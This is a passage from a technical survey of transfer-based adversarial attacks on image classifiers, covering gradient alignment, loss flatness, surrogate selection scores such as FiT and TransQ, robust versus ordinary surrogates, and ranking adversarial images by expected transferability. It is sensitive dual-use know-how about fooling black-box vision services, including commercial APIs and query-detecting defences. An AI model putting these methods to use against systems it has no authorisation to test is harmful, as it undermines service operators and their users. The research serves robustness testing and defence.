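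Alignment is also a poor guide to which target is more exposed. The ordinary ResNet18's gradients had an average cosine of just 0.014 with those of a label-smoothed VGG16, no larger than one would expect from a single random pair of directions, yet its attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time. With an adversarially trained VGG16, the cosine was 0.131, but the attacks succeeded only 51.3% or 22.5% of the time, depending on how heavily the target was trained. The formula suggests that this second result may occur because adversarial training tends to shrink the target's gradients, so even a well-aligned perturbation raises the loss only slightly. The formula doesn't explain the first result, because a linear approximation around the original image misses something important about how that attack succeeds.

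### One surrogate followed through training

Alignment can change considerably while a single surrogate is being trained. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). They saved each model after every epoch, used every second saved version to generate attacks, and tested the attacks on five separately trained targets. They measured the target's accuracy on the attacked images, so lower accuracy means a better attack.

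Higher alignment correlated with lower target accuracy in all 25 surrogate-target pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.99, and all were significant at the 0.1% level. However, neighbouring epochs of one model are very similar, so they aren't independent observations and the significance levels probably overstate the evidence.

Alignment and transfer were related overall in every pair, but alignment was often a poor guide to which epoch to choose. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer also improved. In many pairs it then stayed high while the attacks became less effective, so a tester who followed alignment could have kept training past the best point and ended up with a much weaker attack. Against a GoogLeNet target, a momentum attack made on the best intermediate ResNet18 left accuracy at 5.6%, compared with 26.6% for the same attack made on the fully trained version.

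Curvature helps to fill this gap. For four of the five surrogates, the curvature of the loss dipped at the best epoch and rose again later. MobileNetV2 had no such dip, and its alignment tracked success most closely, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.99, compared with −0.53 to −0.84 for the other four. This fits the idea that alignment is enough to predict success when curvature has little separate effect, although one architecture is weak evidence.

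Miller and Vosoughi's regression on alignment and curvature across all the targets accounted for 68% of the variation in target accuracy. They had to fit a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, and those constants ranged from 14.0 to 27.5 percentage points. Two surrogates with identical alignment and curvature could therefore have predicted accuracies more than 13 points apart. A tester would have no constant for an architecture that was not in the study.

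### What a tester can measure

Smoothness is a local-only measure, since it requires only the surrogate and some ordinary images. Loss variability is also local-only, but the tester has to train the surrogate repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Target gradient size and alignment with the target are diagnostic measures.

If a black-box target returns precise confidence scores, two queries per image can partly measure how well its gradient agrees with the surrogate's. The queries, one before and one after a tiny step along the surrogate's gradient, give the change in the target's loss. Dividing that change by the step length estimates the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, but not either factor separately. Rounding in the scores could easily hide such a small change, and a target that returns only labels would usually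 show no change.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* proposes using alignment between local models as a proxy for alignment with the target, because angles obey the triangle inequality. If a surrogate's gradient is close in direction to that of a second local model, and the second model's gradient is close to the target's, then the surrogate's gradient can't be far from the target's.

The argument is valid, but the angles between real models' gradients are too large for it to help. Suppose the second local model is 82° from the target, as ResNet18 is from VGG16 above, and the surrogate is only 30° from the second model. The surrogate could then be anywhere from 52° to 112° from the target, which means a cosine between 0.62 and −0.37. That range includes both excellent surrogates and ones whose gradients point away from the target's.

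Any case for the substitute therefore has to be empirical, and the paper offers some evidence. Among ResNet18 models, those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation aligned better with models from every other training method than ordinarily trained ones did. They also aligned better with VGG16 targets. Alignment rose from 0.141 to 0.196 for an ordinarily trained VGG16 and improved for the five other versions too. This supports using local alignment to compare training methods, but the evidence covers only one pair of architectures on one dataset. Results for input-gradient regularisation were less consistent. Models trained with it aligned well with some local models, but aligned no better with the ordinarily trained VGG16 than ordinarily trained models did.

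A tester with held-out local models can also attack them directly and count how often they fail, without comparing gradients. Miller and Vosoughi found that, for every attack they tried except one, the same surrogate epoch was best across targets, so results on other local models would usually have identified it. Local alignment is worth computing only if it improves on this simpler test.

### Flat regions around the finished image

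Flatness describes the loss around a single finished adversarial image, so it might distinguish between examples made on the same surrogate, which smoothness cannot do. It can also be measured using only local models.

An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss might find two images. The first has a loss of 5, which drops to 1 if the image changes slightly. The second has a loss of 4, which stays above 3.5 nearby. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted a little, the second image will have the higher loss on the target, even though its loss on the surrogate is lower.

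Several 2025 papers support the link between flatness and transfer. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* added a modification to five existing attacks. In every case, average flatness increased and so did the average success rate on nine ordinary targets. But the modification also made the attack pattern less sensitive to its exact position in the image, so the improvement can't be attributed to flatness alone. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* plotted the loss around adversarial versions of four randomly chosen images and credited its method's better transfer to the flatter peaks. The four plots are only an illustration and don't measure how well flatness predicts success.

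Flatness is no use on its own, because an unaltered photograph can lie in a wide, flat region of low loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) says that an attack must keep the loss both high and flat, and calls this a significant challenge. A tester would need to decide how much loss to give up for a flatter peak.

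The surrogate and target also have to be similar enough for local flatness to carry over. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves that flatness improves transfer if the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. It then argues that a region found by treating several different surrogates alike may be sharp on the target, where a slight change in the loss can undo the attack. The tester can measure flatness locally but cannot check locally whether a hidden target is similar enough to the surrogate.

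Which of two attacks works better can depend on the target. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* compares RAP and PGN, two attacks that seek flat regions. RAP did slightly better than PGN on a MobileNet (89.1% against 85.9%) but much worse on ViT-B/16, a transformer with a very different architecture (23.7% against 50.7%). Ranking the attacks only by how flat their images were on the surrogate would have been wrong for one of the two targets, whichever attack produced the flatter images.

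## Choosing which local model to use

A tester can usually download dozens of classifiers and must choose one to build the attack on. Smoothness is only a partial guide, since the smoothest surrogate often isn't the best. Researchers have also tried ranking candidates by how closely they resemble the target, how well attacks built on them work on other local models, and how robust they are.

### Why success rates can favour the wrong surrogate

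Suppose a tester attacks one photograph using two surrogates. The first is easy to fool, so its attack stops after changing the pixels by 4 units on average. Going further in the same direction would fool the target at 6 units, but at 4 the image fails to transfer. The second surrogate is robust, so its attack has to go to 20 units. Its direction is worse, since it takes 15 units to fool the target, but the image transfers because the change is larger than that.

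The second surrogate looks better by attack success rate (ASR), but only the first can work if the tester may change the image by at most 10 units. Giving every attack the same limit removes this error, but the surrogates may rank differently at another limit.

Maho and colleagues therefore keep only the direction of the surrogate's change. They move the image along that direction and record the smallest change at which the target fails. They call this the distortion, and it is roughly the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. They then compare it with two other attacks on the same target, a white-box attack and a query-only attack that uses no surrogate:

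score = (query-only distortion − transfer distortion) / (query-only distortion − white-box distortion)

Each distortion is an average over the test images. If the query-only attack needs 9 units of distortion and the white-box attack needs 1, a transfer attack that needs 5 scores 0.5. One that needs 11 scores −0.25, which is worse than using no surrogate. Dividing by the gap between the two reference attacks keeps a surrogate's score from rising just because the target is fragile.

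### Forty-eight models as surrogates and targets

The study used 48 ImageNet classifiers from 15 architecture families, one of them adversarially trained. Each served as both surrogate and target, giving 2,304 pairs. Maho and colleagues built transfer attacks from 100 images with three methods. DI alters the image at random during the attack, TAIG combines several techniques, and DWP uses pruned copies of the surrogate. For the main comparisons, they excluded surrogates from the target's family, which left about 45 candidates per target.

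Against the target CoatLite-small, the white-box attack fooled the model on half the images at a distortion of 0.19, while the query-only attack needed 9.7. A tester who picked a surrogate at random had almost an even chance of doing worse than the query-only attack. The average score over all targets was also below zero for every transfer method (−0.16 for DI, −0.12 for TAIG and −0.72 for DWP).

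The choice of surrogate can greatly change the distortion needed to fool the target. In one of their examples, a photograph of a tram attacked on a DPN92, the best surrogate's direction needed a distortion of 6.9, a randomly chosen surrogate's needed 33.3, and the worst surrogate's needed 128.7, which destroys the picture.

Images like this can also make a transfer attack's average score negative even when the attack wins on most images. Suppose the query-only attack needs 9 units on each of four images, while a transfer attack needs 3 units on three of them and 35 on the fourth. The transfer attack wins on three of the four images, but its score is negative because it averages 11 units, compared with 9 for the query-only attack.

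The comparison also doesn't account for the number of queries each attack uses. The query-only result is the best of three attacks with 2,000 queries each, so it takes 6,000 queries per image. A transfer attack that scores zero has matched the query-only result with far fewer queries.

In another respect the score overstates transfer, because it is calculated as if the tester could find the exact distance at which the target fails. Finding it takes several queries per image, each with the same picture perturbed at a different strength, and stateful defences are designed to detect that pattern. A tester who can't make these queries has to choose the strength in advance and may choose badly.

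### A score for choosing surrogates

Maho and colleagues' selection score, FiT, combines two measures introduced earlier, ModSim (the surrogate's similarity to the target) and TransQ (the quality of the adversarial example):

FiT = ModSim × TransQ

TransQ is one divided by the average distortion an example needs to fool the other local models. An example made on surrogate A that needs 5 units has a TransQ of 0.20, and one made on surrogate B that needs 8 units has a TransQ of 0.125. If ModSim is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, the FiT scores are 0.100 and 0.0875, so the tester uses A even though B is more similar to the target.

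| How the tester picks the surrogate | Advance queries to the target | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| ModSim | 200 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| TransQ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| FiT | 200 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Perfect choice for each image | Not available in practice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Without contacting the target, TransQ closes 62% to 79% of the gap between random and perfect choice, depending on the attack. The 200 queries raise this to between 67% and 82%. Someone who already has a large collection of local models gains little from the queries.

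The table is a little unfair to ModSim, which gives each surrogate one value and therefore picks the same surrogate for every image. TransQ can choose a different surrogate for each image, which can help because, on average, another surrogate beat the best single one on about 40% of images. ModSim also gives a pair of models the same value in both directions, although attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other.

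The results also include a row labelled "ASR", which the paper doesn't explain. If it means choosing the surrogate by its success rate, the usual measure, then that method did worse than choosing at random for all three attacks.

TransQ saves queries but takes a lot of computing. With 45 candidate models, the tester has to make 45 versions of each image and test each version on all 45 models, which is about 2,000 searches per image. A plain average could also give too much weight to one very robust local model, because fooling that model takes such large changes. Maho and colleagues tried a second version that scales each model's distortions by its own white-box and query-only results, but for single surrogates it did slightly worse than the plain average.

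The hidden targets in this test came from the same pool of public ImageNet models as the held-out local models, which favours TransQ. A company's model, with different training data and a defence in front of it, may be much less similar to the tester's local models.

### Several surrogates instead of one

A tester can avoid part of the problem by attacking several surrogates at once. Three random surrogates scored 0.43 with DI and 0.40 with TAIG, compared with 0.40 and 0.27 for the single surrogate that FiT chose. But with DWP, the three random surrogates scored only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for FiT's choice.

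Selecting surrogates still helps when an attack uses three of them. The three with the highest FiT scores gave 0.64, 0.55 and 0.35 for the three attacks, compared with 0.72, 0.62 and 0.46 for the best possible trio. Choosing surrogates well helped more than adding more of them. Against the model xCiT-nano, 20 random surrogates reached 0.47, while three chosen with FiT reached 0.56. Adding random surrogates beyond the fifth brought negligible gains.

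Choosing a good surrogate was not enough when the attack was designed only to fool that surrogate. Maho and colleagues used FiT to choose surrogates for four ordinary white-box attacks, and all four scored below zero on average. But these attacks did beat DI on images that needed only a small change. Using FiT to choose both the attack and the surrogate for each image raised the score to 0.48, the best result for a single surrogate.

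### Architecture is a useful but unreliable guide

The simplest way to look for a similar surrogate is to choose one with a similar architecture. This often worked in the 48-model study, where transfer between MobileNetV2 and RexNet models scored close to 0.7. But an EfficientNet-B0 transferred better to a large MixNet than a medium MixNet did, and ConViT models transferred exceptionally well to Twins models despite their very different design. Some models were good or bad surrogates for almost any target. One distilled PiT model transferred well to everything, while a DPN68b always transferred poorly.

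*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on 12 ImageNet models, three from each of four families. Two of the families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, are built from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. The other two, ViT and Swin, are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image. In all four families, attacks transferred considerably between models of the same family.

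Between families, the broad type of architecture was less helpful. Of the other families, ConvNeXt transferred best to ResNet, as expected, since both are convolutional. But transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, which is a transformer. ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers, so sorting models only into convolutional networks and transformers would miss this similarity.

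### Comparing the changes that fool each model

Zheng and colleagues propose adversarial divergence as a more direct measure of similarity. Many different changes to a given photograph will fool a model, and some kinds are more common than others. They estimate this distribution for the surrogate and for the target, then calculate how far apart the two are. A low value means similar changes fool both models.

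The calculation uses a normalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, the ordinary form adds up P × log(P/Q) over all possible outcomes. Suppose there are only two kinds of change, and that model A's successful changes divide 50:50 between them while model B's divide 90:10. The divergence of A from B is:

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The divergence of B from A is about 0.37. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can therefore differ by direction, as transfer does, whereas ModSim cannot.

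Zheng and colleagues calculated the measure for all 144 ordered pairs of their 12 models and compared the results with the success rates of two attacks. Pairs with more transfer had lower divergence, and the two patterns matched closely.

The match may look stronger than it is, because 12 of the 144 pairs compare a model with itself and another 24 compare two models from the same family. Any sensible measure of similarity would get most of those right. A tester who already knows the target's family needs to rank the other 108 pairs. A close overall match between the two grids also doesn't show how often the surrogate with the lowest divergence is the best one.

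The measure is also circular for a hidden target, because the tester needs successful attacks on the target to learn which changes fool it, and the surrogate is supposed to supply those attacks. Zheng and colleagues say that a tester who can query the target could calculate the divergence and then adjust the surrogate to match. This would make the measure query-based, and it would probably need more than a few queries. When the successful changes come from the target's gradients, the measure is diagnostic.

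Divergence can also be used to compare local models with each other. If two candidates diverge very little, including both in a group adds little variety, so Zheng and colleagues suggest leaving one out. This complements FiT, which scores each candidate separately and could choose three near-duplicates for a tester who wants three surrogates.

### Comparing embeddings

Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, compare how two models represent ordinary images. Before an image classifier chooses a label, it converts the picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The method has four steps:

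1. Run the same images through the surrogate and the target and collect both sets of embeddings.
2. Use an algorithm called UMAP to turn the surrogate's embeddings into a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together.
3. Place the target's embeddings on the same map.
4. Calculate the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of points.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Dale and colleagues scale it so that it can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that a single stray point can determine the value even if all the others overlap.

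The method uses the target's internal activations, so by the definitions used here it is a diagnostic measure. They describe it as suitable for black-box models because it doesn't use the target's weights. If a service returned embeddings, you could compute the measure from queries, but the experiments used about 10,000 to 40,000 images each, far more than the 200 that ModSim needs.

The published evidence doesn't support the claim that models with closer embeddings are better surrogates. Dale and colleagues tested five models on three sets of images and report a correlation of −0.56 between embedding distance and the target's accuracy under attack. Because a successful attack lowers accuracy, as they note when defining the measure, the negative correlation means that attacks tended to work better when the models were further apart. They interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that short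 distances go with successful attacks.

Even this reversed relationship seems to come mainly from combining three different sets of images. The paper lists results for each pair of models, and 53 of them have both values. Separate calculations from those figures give:

| Images | Pairs | Mean distance | Mean accuracy under attack | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 20 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.14 |
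| RESISC45 (aerial views) | 16 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| SI-Score (objects on altered backgrounds) | 17 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The clothing images combine long distances with low accuracy, while the SI-Score images combine short distances with high accuracy. Pooling them therefore produces a strong negative correlation, even though no single set has one. If closeness predicted success, the correlations in the last column would be positive. Only SI-Score shows any sign of this, and a correlation based on 17 independent pairs would have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. These pairs aren't independent, because the same five models appear repeatedly.

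Swapping the surrogate and target changes the distance between them, because the map is always fitted to the surrogate. On the clothing images, the distance was 0.12 with a ResNet surrogate and a MobileNet target, but 0.91 with the roles swapped. Some asymmetry is desirable, since transfer is asymmetric too. Here, however, the attack worked better at the larger distance, where accuracy under attack was 25%, compared with 79% at the smaller one.

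### Does a robust surrogate transfer better?

Robustness is one of the easiest local-only measures to obtain, because a tester can measure it by attacking the candidate model directly. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that among ten defended surrogates, robustness did not reliably correlate with how well attacks transferred.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They attacked an ordinary ResNet50 and four defended ImageNet models, using both ordinary and robust surrogates. On the ordinary target, the average attack success rate was 35.19 percentage points higher with ordinary surrogates. On the defended targets, it was 6.42 points higher with robust surrogates.

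The gap is visible in the results for two of their attacks:

| Attack and surrogate | ASR on an ordinary ResNet50 | ASR on a robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, ordinary | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| GHOST, robust | 17.95% | 8.16% |
| BASES, ordinary | 81.08% | 1.26% |
| BASES, robust | 17.94% | 12.55% |

GHOST gives the cleaner comparison because both of its surrogates have the same architecture. BASES uses a group of surrogates and feedback from the target. Its ordinary group had ten models. Its robust group included a Swin-B, which is a smaller relative of the Swin-L target and has the same kind of defence, so part of the improvement against Swin-L may come from a closer match in architecture or training.

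Both papers can be right because they vary different things. Djilani and colleagues compare surrogates with and without a defence. The correlations cover only defended surrogates attacking defended targets, so every candidate already has a defence, the property that matters most.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* provides the evidence for both points. Before calculating the correlations, it compared undefended surrogates with the least robust, median and most robust defended models. The table shows the average increase in the target's error rate across nine attacks, in percentage points.

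| Target | Undefended surrogate | Least robust defended | Median defended | Most robust defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Whether the surrogate has a defence matters more than how good the defence is. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, switching from an undefended surrogate to the least robust defended one added 4.6 points. Switching from that one to the most robust added only another 1.1, and the median model did better than either. On ImageNet, the same two switches added 1.7 and 1.0 points.

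Djilani and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets agreed better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Zheng and colleagues examined which spatial frequencies affect each model's answer (low frequencies correspond to broad shapes, high ones to fine detail). Adversarially trained models relied mainly on frequencies that had little effect on ordinary models, so a change that exploits the frequencies one kind of model relies on is less likely to affect the other kind.

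LGV was an exception in both papers that tested it. It trains the surrogate further before using it, and both papers suggest that this removes some of the surrogate's robustness. On undefended CIFAR-10 targets, LGV added 89.5 points of error even when it started from the most robust surrogate, compared with 92.5 when it started from undefended ones. A tester should therefore consider the model that the attack ends up using, which may differ considerably from the one they downloaded.

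### When the target's defence is unknown

Matching the target's defence requires knowing whether it has one. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the target's total error rates were:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The wrong choice costs 56 points on an undefended target and 14 on a defended one. If p is the chance that the target is undefended, the two surrogates give the same expected error rate when:

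85.55p + 15.68(1 − p) = 29.82p + 29.47(1 − p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.20, so a tester who wants the highest expected error should use the undefended surrogate if they think the target has more than a 20% chance of being undefended. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 0.22. A tester who wants to know the worst case should use both surrogates, since a low error rate from one may only mean that it was the wrong kind.

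The paper also treats the choice as a game in which the defender decides whether to defend the model and the attacker chooses a surrogate. Revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by at most 1.04 points. That gain is much smaller than the loss from a wrong guess because an attacker in the game can predict that a sensible defender will usually defend. A tester who knows nothing about a company's habits can't make that prediction.

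Some targets don't fit either category. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines a robust model with an ordinary one. Among the models they selected, it ranked second in robustness to a strong white-box attack, yet several transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates worked better on it than on models with much older and simpler defences. They suspect that the ordinary model makes it vulnerable to these attacks. A tester who used only robust surrogates because this target was reported to have a strong defence could miss its main weakness.

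### Different training, data and labels

If no local model matches the target in both architecture and training, matching the training seems to be the better choice. Zheng and colleagues compared a ResNet50, a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B with adversarially trained versions of all three. With DI, the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet50 was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, and the ordinary ResNet50 did worse despite having the target's architecture. When the target was the ordinary ConvNeXt-B, the ordinary Swin-B was a better surrogate than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B.

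There is less evidence about differences in data. Zheng and colleagues hold the training data and objective fixed to isolate the effect of architecture, and all 48 models in the earlier study classify ImageNet images. Dale and colleagues use clothing and aerial photographs that differ greatly from ImageNet, but their surrogate and target always share the original training data and the new task.

Choosing a surrogate is harder for commercial services because outsiders usually don't know how the provider trained the model. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found no simple rule for choosing one for such services, but the choice can still matter a great deal. In the Alibaba Cloud test described earlier, a lightly adversarially trained surrogate nearly doubled the success rate at the lower limit.

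Some measures can still be calculated when the surrogate and target use different labels. ModSim uses mutual information, which measures how much one model's answer reveals about the other's. If the surrogate outputs "tram" whenever the target outputs "public transport", the answers are closely related even though the labels never match. TransQ only requires each local model to change its own answer. Both measures therefore work with different labels for an untargeted attack, although they may not predict success equally well. A targeted attack is harder because the tester must first decide which surrogate class corresponds to the desired answer on the target.

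If the target accepts queries, the tester can also try a few adversarial images from each candidate and keep the surrogate that works best. This requires no assumptions about architecture, data or defences, but it takes many queries. A tester would need roughly 110 images from each of two surrogates to distinguish reliably between success rates of 18.6% and 35.0%, as on Alibaba Cloud (for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Testing 45 candidates this way would take about 5,000 queries, all of them attacks, whereas ModSim scores all 45 with the same 200 ordinary photographs. The tester can use fewer attack queries by first narrowing the list to two or three candidates with TransQ, including one robust and one ordinary model if the target's defence is unknown, and then testing only those.

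## Predicting whether a single example will transfer

Choosing a better surrogate raises the average success rate, but a tester who can make only one attempt needs to know whether a particular image will transfer. Katzir and Elovici argue that nobody can make this prediction in practice without seeing the target's parameters.

### The argument from decision boundaries

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each assigned to a class and separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial image fools the surrogate because one of the surrogate's boundaries separates it from the original image, and it transfers if one of the target's boundaries also separates the two. Predicting transfer therefore requires predicting where the target's boundary lies near the adversarial image.

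According to Katzir and Elovici, the decision boundary depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and chance. A neural network starts training from random weights. Training largely overrides their effect in parts of the image space with many examples, but where examples are sparse it may barely move the boundary, leaving it close to its random starting position. A tester might find out what data and algorithm a company used, but not which random weights its network started from.

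This shows that luck matters, but not how much. If retraining moved the boundaries only slightly, most adversarial images would get the same result on every retrained copy of the target, and a tester could predict that result by training a few copies. So the claim that prediction is impossible depends on the experiments.

### A hundred targets that differ only by chance

Katzir and Elovici first trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used it as the surrogate. They took 1,000 images, made 100 adversarial versions of each, and tried all 100,000 on 100 targets. The targets had the same design and training data as the surrogate and differed only in their initial weights. An adversarial image's expected transfer rate is the share of the 100 targets it fools.

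They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 versions of each of 100 photographs and 101 copies of VGG-19, one of which was the surrogate. They also tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees.

| Targets | Mean untargeted transfer | Mean targeted transfer | Standard deviation among versions of one image | Standard deviation across all examples |
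|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | 8% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 networks | 36% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| MNIST random forests | 74% | Not reported | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A targeted transfer here means the target gives the same wrong answer as the surrogate. No MNIST image had a targeted rate above 60%, and very few averaged 80% or more even for untargeted transfer. Even someone who knew everything about the target except its random weights would have found almost no digits close to certain to transfer.

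The choice of attack probably lowered these rates. It produces images very close to the surrogate's boundary, where a small difference between two models is most likely to change the result. An attack that pushes images further past the boundary should be less sensitive to such differences.

### What the starting image reveals

The same data support a weaker claim, that on MNIST the starting image is a good predictor of the chance of success. Expected transfer varied far less among versions of one image than across all the examples. This is partly because most digits hardly ever transferred, so their versions had little room to differ. A tester can still use this result by discarding those digits.

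The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the example itself determines. If the overall success rate is m, the variance of a single yes-or-no attempt is m(1 − m). For untargeted attacks on MNIST:

- The total variance is 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.074.
- The variance between examples in expected transfer is 0.18² ≈ 0.032.

The ratio is about 44%. The other 56% depends on which of the 100 targets the example is tested on, and the targets differ only by chance. Katzir and Elovici are therefore right that even complete knowledge of an example could not determine the result on a single target. But a tester who knew every example's expected transfer could rank the examples much better than random guessing would.

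On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 88%, but this figure deserves less weight. For the share to be that high, nearly every example would have to fool either almost all the targets or almost none. But Katzir and Elovici report that perfect transfer was extremely rare, so they may have calculated one of these figures differently.

Attacks on larger models also transfer more easily from some source images than from others. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) transferred attacks from one vision transformer to a larger one, using 19,025 source images. With PGD, a standard iterative attack, the average transfer rate was 67% over all the images, 53% for the hardest tenth and 86% for the easiest tenth. With CW, which looks for very small changes, the rates were 27%, 12% and 57%. Choosing the easiest tenth therefore more than doubled CW's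 success rate, though 43% of those attacks still failed.

### Disagreement between surrogates, and unfamiliar targets

Katzir and Elovici also tested whether a surrogate's random initialization affects transfer. They trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights, attacked the same CIFAR-10 photographs with identical settings, and compared the results on 100 targets.

| | Targeted | Untargeted |
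|---|---|---|
| Both surrogates gave the same result | 82% | 80% |
| The same, leaving out examples that fooled no target from either surrogate | 14% | 27% |

They take the lower row as evidence that laboratory testing cannot predict transfer. However, leaving out the shared failures removes most of what the two surrogates agreed on, and a correct prediction of failure is useful to someone who must avoid a failed attempt.

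The remaining agreement between surrogates is more informative than it looks. If the figures count single attempts (one image on one target), the untargeted column implies that about 73% of attempts failed from both surrogates, 7% succeeded from both and 20% succeeded from only one. An image's counterpart from the other surrogate succeeded about 43% of the time when the image itself succeeded, and about 12% of the time when it failed. The result from one surrogate is therefore a strong signal for ranking, though far from a certain prediction.

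The comparison also doesn't test whether an adversarial image made with one surrogate fools another, because each surrogate produced its own image. That test would be more useful to a tester, who can run a finished image through a second local model.

The random forests are a more serious problem for prediction. Each example's expected transfer to the networks correlated only weakly with its expected transfer to the forests, at 0.24, and the average transfer rate rose from 8% on the networks to 74% on the forests. Transfer also varied more between examples on the forests. A wider spread makes ranking more worthwhile if the tester can identify the top examples, although Katzir and Elovici argue that it makes transfer even harder to predict. The low correlation shows that a tester could not use neural networks to identify the top examples for random forests, so any local models used for prediction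 have to resemble the target.

### Expected transferability

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, turn this into a method. Elovici is an author of both papers, and Levy and colleagues published the ranking work in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024. They treat the hidden target as a random draw from F, the set of all models that fit what the tester knows about it. The expected transferability of an adversarial image x′ with correct label y is the probability that such a model gets it wrong:

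S(x′) = the average over models f in F of [f(x′) ≠ y]

The bracket is 1 if the model gives any wrong answer and 0 otherwise. A tester can't train every possible model, but can average the bracket over a few held-out local models. With three models, the estimate can take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many examples may tie for first place.

Levy and colleagues break the ties with confidence. For n held-out models, their score is:

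score(x′) = (1/n) × the sum over the models of (1 − the model's confidence in the correct class)

Suppose two images fool all three held-out models. The models' confidence in the correct class is 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 for the first image, and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 for the second. Scoring by the fraction of models fooled gives both images a 1, while subtracting the average confidence from 1 gives them 0.85 and 0.60. The tester would submit the first image because it fooled the models by a wider margin.

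In a trial on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as both surrogate and target, 98% of the examples fooled the surrogate but only about 20% fooled the target, so local success could hardly separate the examples that transferred from those that didn't. The confidence score ranked the examples better than counting successes did, especially near the top of the list.

### How much ranking gains

The main experiments used four sets of images and five architectures, each serving as both surrogate and target. Three other models ranked the examples. Their architectures differed from the target's, except that when the target was a vision transformer, one of the three was a vision transformer of a different size. All attacks were untargeted, and Levy and colleagues removed images that were misclassified before the attack.

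The table gives the average target ASR for the top-ranked examples over 25 pairs of surrogate and target attacked with PGD. These averages were calculated separately from the published results.

| Images | Random choice | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% | Best possible top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 65% | 76% | 84% | 100% |
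| Road signs | 13% | 35% | 45% | 59% | 74% |

These are large gains. On ImageNet, the top-ranked 5% of examples succeeded at least 93% of the time for every surrogate-target pair. Five of the 25 pairs match a surrogate with a target from the same family, but leaving them out hardly changes the ImageNet averages (31% for random choice and 98% for the top 5%). The road-sign results look worse partly because so few examples transferred that, for many pairs, even a perfect ranking could not have filled the top 5% with successes.

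Levy and colleagues also tried ranking by the surrogate's own confidence. This baseline prefers photographs that the surrogate was unsure about before the attack. For this comparison, they drew 100 images for each pair, made more than two dozen adversarial versions of each, kept the version that ranked highest, and then ranked the images. The averages for the top five images are:

| Images | Random choice | Surrogate's confidence | Three held-out models |
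|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33% | 31% | 98% |
| Chest X-rays | 46% | 50% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 35% | 83% |
| Road signs | 11% | 5% | 46% |

With five images per pair, the small differences between random choice and the surrogate's confidence mean little, but the held-out models' advantage is much too large to be luck. A second baseline, which measured how much random noise changed the surrogate's confidence, did no better on ImageNet, at 27%.

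The baselines are rather weak, though. Both use only the unaltered photograph and one model, whereas the held-out approach uses the finished adversarial image and three models. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using extra models and how much from evaluating the finished image.

### Choosing the image or choosing the perturbation

A tester who can pick any image from a large pool has a large advantage over one who must alter a particular image. Levy and colleagues tested the harder case by choosing the best of about two dozen altered versions of each image. In many situations this improved transfer only modestly, and less than choosing among images did. That fits the MNIST result, where the starting image mattered far more than the version.

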